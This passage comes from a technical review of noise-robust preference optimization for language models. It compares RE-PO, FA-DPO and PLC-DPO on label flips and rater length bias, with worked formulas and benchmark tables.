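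The main LatentCP-DPO experiment used rankings of six responses rather than pairs, with Qwen3-8B and the public dataset Nectar. LatentCP-DPO predicted 66.6 percent of pairwise preferences correctly, compared with 66.5 percent for DPO, and its sets of plausible rankings were 2.8 percent smaller. The experiment included no added noise or bias. Its settings, α = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, wouldn't suit pairs because every best gap would be zero.

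### RE-PO: estimating each rater's reliability

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that each comparison has a noise-free label and that rater k records it correctly with probability η. They estimate η and train the model together, using expectation-maximization, a standard method for data with hidden variables. It alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate the probability w that each recorded label is correct. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability p = σ(h), then w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).
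2. Train the model with w as the soft target, and set each rater's η to the average w of that rater's labels.

In practice, RE-PO does both on each small batch and updates η as a running average. For a rater with η = 0.9, w starts at 0.9 because the untrained model gives the recorded winner a probability of p = 0.5. It rises to 0.99 if training raises p to 0.9, and falls to 0.5 if training lowers p to 0.1.

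On the log-odds scale, the first step is simply

logit(w) = h + logit(η)

If η is above 0.5, the target is always higher than the model's current prediction, so a suspicious label still pushes the model toward the recorded winner, but very weakly. A label with w near 0 can reverse the direction of training only when η is below 0.5, although Cao and colleagues describe such a label as reversing it without stating this condition. RE-PO's update is the same as in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 adjustment for careless raters, except that RE-PO learns the error rate. Both methods have the drawback that a pair with one label has no finite best gap.

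Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates of η converge to the true values if the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. In a test with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, they added random errors to copies of a dataset and found that the estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones.

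On UltraFeedback, which doesn't identify raters, RE-PO treated all labels as coming from one rater. It raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5 to 35.5 percent for Mistral 7B and from 40.8 to 44.1 percent for Llama 3 8B. Label smoothing reached 29.7 percent for Mistral and 41.3 percent for Llama. The Mistral gain depends on tuning the starting value of η, since other values gave about 31 percent. On MultiPref, where RE-PO could estimate a separate η for each of 227 people, the gains were 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama. RE-PO did less well in the *PLC-DPO* benchmark, where its win rate against DPO averaged 49.2 percent over 57 combinations of dataset, model and test.

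A shared bias can make biased raters look more reliable than unbiased ones. Suppose two responses are equally good, but most raters favor length, and the model has learned to give the longer response a probability of 0.95. Raters who also pick it 95 percent of the time get a reliability of η = 1. A rater who ignores length picks it half the time and gets η = 0.5, so that rater's votes no longer affect training. The same would happen to a rater with a legitimate minority taste. RE-PO assigned low reliability to a group of MultiPref raters, but this doesn't show whether they were careless or had different preferences.

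RE-PO can catch a bias in the labels only when the starting model doesn't share it, because the model's earlier training then supplies some outside evidence. In one example from UltraFeedback, the prompt asked for a single category number. The response labeled as the winner gave the right number followed by a long series of unrelated problems, while the loser gave the number and one short explanation. RE-PO estimated a probability of 0.037 that this label was correct.

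### FA-DPO: estimating which pairs have flipped labels

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lets the error rate vary with the content of the pair. Its method, FA-DPO, uses the loss from the 2017 adjustment for careless raters, but replaces the single error rate with ε, the estimated chance that each pair's label is flipped. A logistic regression predicts ε from the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, probabilities under the model and implied rewards. FA-DPO trains the language model briefly, fits the regression, and then alternates between the two.

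Unlike RE-PO with a reliable rater, FA-DPO can reverse a label, because its flip rate ε can exceed 0.5. But the loss alone can't determine which labels to reverse. A gap of 2 with a flip rate of 0.2 gives the recorded label the same probability as a gap of −2 with a flip rate of 0.8. Xu and colleagues prove that training recovers the right preferences if the flip rates are accurate, and that the flip rates converge quickly if the model's preferences are accurate. Neither result guarantees success when the flip rates and the model's preferences both start out wrong.

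The FA-DPO experiments simulate systematic error more closely than most, because the label flips depended on features of the pair. A randomly initialised logistic model chose which labels to flip, and FA-DPO was limited to the length features so that it couldn't match that model exactly. The table shows results with 40 percent of labels flipped. Accuracy is measured on clean held-out pairs, and the win rate is against the starting model.

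| Model and data | DPO accuracy | FA-DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | FA-DPO win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9 | 70.8 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| Pythia 1B, HH Golden | 58.6 | 98.8 | 26.9 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0 | 78.9 | 56.1 | 68.5 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1 | 78.5 | 35.4 | 59.0 |

These are large gains, and the learned flip probabilities correlated at 0.94 with the true ones. But the setup was favorable, because a logistic model also generated the errors and length explained much of them.

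FA-DPO can't model a rater bias toward longer responses. Its features stay the same when the two responses swap places, so the flip rate can depend on how much the lengths differ but not on which response is longer. If p* = 0.5, random flips leave it at 0.5 whatever their rate. FA-DPO therefore treats a 60:40 vote for the longer of two equally good responses as a real preference. Explaining the vote as an error would require a flip rate of 20 percent when the correct label favors the shorter response and zero when it favors the longer one. RE-PO has the same limitation because a rater's η doesn't depend on the responses.

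### PLC-DPO: checking labels against the model's own margin

In *PLC-DPO*, Cho and colleagues divide each pair's training signal among three states: clean, flipped and tied. The method works as follows:

1. Compute the implied reward gap h in favor of the recorded winner. Subtract the running average over recent pairs and divide by the running standard deviation to get a standardised gap z.
2. Convert z into three weights that add up to 1. A high z favors "clean", a low z favors "flipped", and a value near zero gives "tied" its largest weight.
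3. Combine three losses with these weights: the DPO loss for the recorded label, the DPO loss for the opposite label, and log(1 + e^|h|), which is lowest at h = 0.
4. Mix the result with plain DPO. In the default setup, the first 7 percent of training uses only DPO. After that, the correction gets up to 85 percent of the weight, depending on how clearly one state dominates.

Because z is relative to the average, the method can reverse a label that the model already agrees with. For example, if a pair has h = 0.5 when the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1, then z = −1. If the three states start with equal weights, the default settings then give "flipped" a weight of 0.91. With those starting weights, "tied" also can never exceed one third, and the correction switches off entirely when "tied" reaches that value.

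Cho and colleagues tested random label flips with Qwen2.5 1.5B on the 80 Vicuna prompts. The table gives percentage win rates against a DPO model trained on clean labels. ROPO combines a noise-tolerant loss with filtering.

| Method | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-PO | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| ROPO | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

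With 80 prompts, the standard error is more than five points, but PLC-DPO leads at every flip rate. Tests with Qwen2.5 7B on two other datasets support the advantage under heavy noise. On Nectar, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO trained on the same labels was 50.0 percent without added label flips and 72.3 percent with 30 percent of labels flipped. On ORPO-mix, the win rate rose from 50.9 to 69.5 percent.

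The method was worse at finding flipped labels when Cho and colleagues concentrated the flips on hard pairs. They measured how often a flipped pair had a higher "flipped" weight than an unmodified one, where guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.29 with 5 percent of labels flipped, 0.49 with 20 percent and 0.59 with 30 percent. With 5 percent flipped, "flipped" was the largest weight on 26 percent of all pairs, and the pairs that were actually flipped tended to have lower "flipped" weights than the rest. Some unmodified pairs may already have had wrong labels, so the measure isn't exact. The results are still worrying if raters make most of their mistakes on difficult questions.

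In tests with ties, PLC-DPO increased its lead over DPO, but its "tied" weight was a weak indicator of which pairs were tied. When Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30 percent of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, PLC-DPO's lead grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. But in a model trained on clean data, the "flipped" weight distinguished the equal pairs better (0.66 on the same measure) than the "tied" weight did (0.62). On MultiPref, the average "tied" weight was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for pairs with some disagreement and 0.100 for pairs where most raters declared a tie. These averages are in the right order, but the differences are too small to identify individual disputed pairs.

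### Can the model confirm its own errors?

PLC-DPO creates a feedback loop. If the model wrongly favors the losing response, the method gives the label a high "flipped" weight and trains the model further in the wrong direction, which lowers z and raises the "flipped" weight again. The plain DPO component limits this effect because at least 15 percent of the weight stays on the recorded label. With fixed weights, the best gap for a fully reversed pair is therefore logit(0.15) = −1.73.

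Cho and colleagues checked for this problem in several ways. When 20 percent of labels were randomly flipped, the "flipped" weight separated flipped from unmodified labels with a score of 0.73. Extending the DPO-only phase from 7 to 30 percent of training barely changed that score. The first fifth of training contributed only 1.9 percent of the total correction, so early mistakes had little direct influence. Removing both the DPO-only phase and the check on how clearly one state dominates lowered the average win rate from 59.0 to 48.9 percent.

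Cho and colleagues also compared the weights with a separate reward model on 8,000 held-out pairs. The reward model's rankings differed from the labels on 22.9 percent of pairs, and PLC-DPO's "flipped" weight predicted these differences with a score of 0.78. This is good evidence that the weights aren't just a product of one training run, but weaker evidence against shared bias, because the reward model could have learned the same preference for length. Most of the benchmark scores also came from this reward model. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when the trained model and the reference model share systematic errors.

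A shared bias is particularly dangerous with PLC-DPO, which can treat dissenting votes as errors. Suppose a large panel favors the longer response 60:40, as before, which is a gap of 0.405 in log-odds. The table shows the fitted gap in favor of the longer response in three cases. The RE-PO and FA-DPO row assumes that both methods estimate a 10 percent error rate. The PLC-DPO row shows a worst case in which the method reverses every minority vote at full strength.

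| Method | Equally good | Longer one preferred, p* = 0.7 | Shorter one preferred, p* = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct gap | 0 | 0.85 | −0.85 |
| Plain soft target | 0.41 | 1.25 | −0.44 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| RE-PO or FA-DPO | 0.51 | 1.71 | −0.56 |
| PLC-DPO, worst case | 2.75 | 3.37 | −2.77 |

DPO-PRO removes the bias on equally good pairs, but it also removes the real preference for the better short response. The methods that correct for random errors increase the bias because they treat part of the minority vote as mistakes. A direct test would reverse labels only where the shorter response had won and measure the length of the trained model's answers. None of the experiments above on these methods ran this test.

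### Evidence from outside the votes

If a developer knows the size b of a bias toward longer responses, the correction is simple. Let s be 1 if response 1 is longer, −1 if it is shorter and 0 if the lengths are equal. Training can then include the bias in the predicted vote:

L = −q log σ(h + bs) − (1 − q) log σ(−h − bs)

The best gap is logit(q) − bs, which gives the correct values in all three cases above. The term bs accounts for the bias in the raters' votes, so h doesn't have to fit it. This also works with single votes when the model averages over many pairs, although a memorised unanimous pair still has an infinite gap. Finding b is difficult because it requires a different kind of evidence.

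Expert-checked answers are most useful for questions that ordinary raters can't judge. In the earlier example with a short correct answer, the log-odds of choosing it were 2.96 lower in a mostly uninformed panel than in an informed one. A general length correction of 0.405 is much too small to close that gap, so the developer would need separate estimates for different subjects and levels of difficulty.

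The checked pairs should be a random sample that includes unanimous ones. If a developer sends experts only the pairs that PLC-DPO marks as flipped, the experts will mostly review minority votes and may never see the shared error. RE-PO could also use the checked pairs. If it estimated η only from them, the rater who ignored length would no longer look unreliable. But experts have their own biases and tastes, so replacing a crowd with them can change whose preferences the model learns.

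Rater attributes help when the panel doesn't match the population. In the earlier example where nine raters in ten were young, averaging within each age group and then weighting the groups equally moves the expected share from 0.67 to the correct 0.55. But it also raises the standard error for a panel of ten from 0.15 to 0.26, because half of the estimate now depends on the one older rater's vote. The extra random error is acceptable when the model averages over many pairs, but not when it can memorise each one. Reweighting also can't remove a bias that both groups share.

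Edited pairs measure a bias most directly. A developer writes two versions of the same response that differ only in length or style and asks raters to choose. The versions are meant to be equally good, so the log-odds of the votes estimate the bias b. If 60 percent of 200 votes, each on a separate pair, go to the longer version, the estimate is b = 0.405 with a standard error of 0.14. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.14 in b changes the odds between two responses by a factor of about 4. With 1,000 votes, the factor falls to about 1.9.

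Adding the edited pairs to the training data with a target of 0.5 reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the model can't distinguish the edited pairs from an equal number of pairs with a biased label of 0.6, it learns a gap of 0.20. At β = 0.1, that gap still multiplies the odds of the longer response by 7.4.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the edit isolates the feature being tested. Swapping a name in a signature leaves the rest of the response unchanged, but adding length also changes quality. Filler makes a response worse, so the votes understate the raters' preference for length, while useful detail makes it better, so the votes overstate that preference. As with the legal texts in *JudgmentBench*, someone still has to decide how much of the added length is an improvement.
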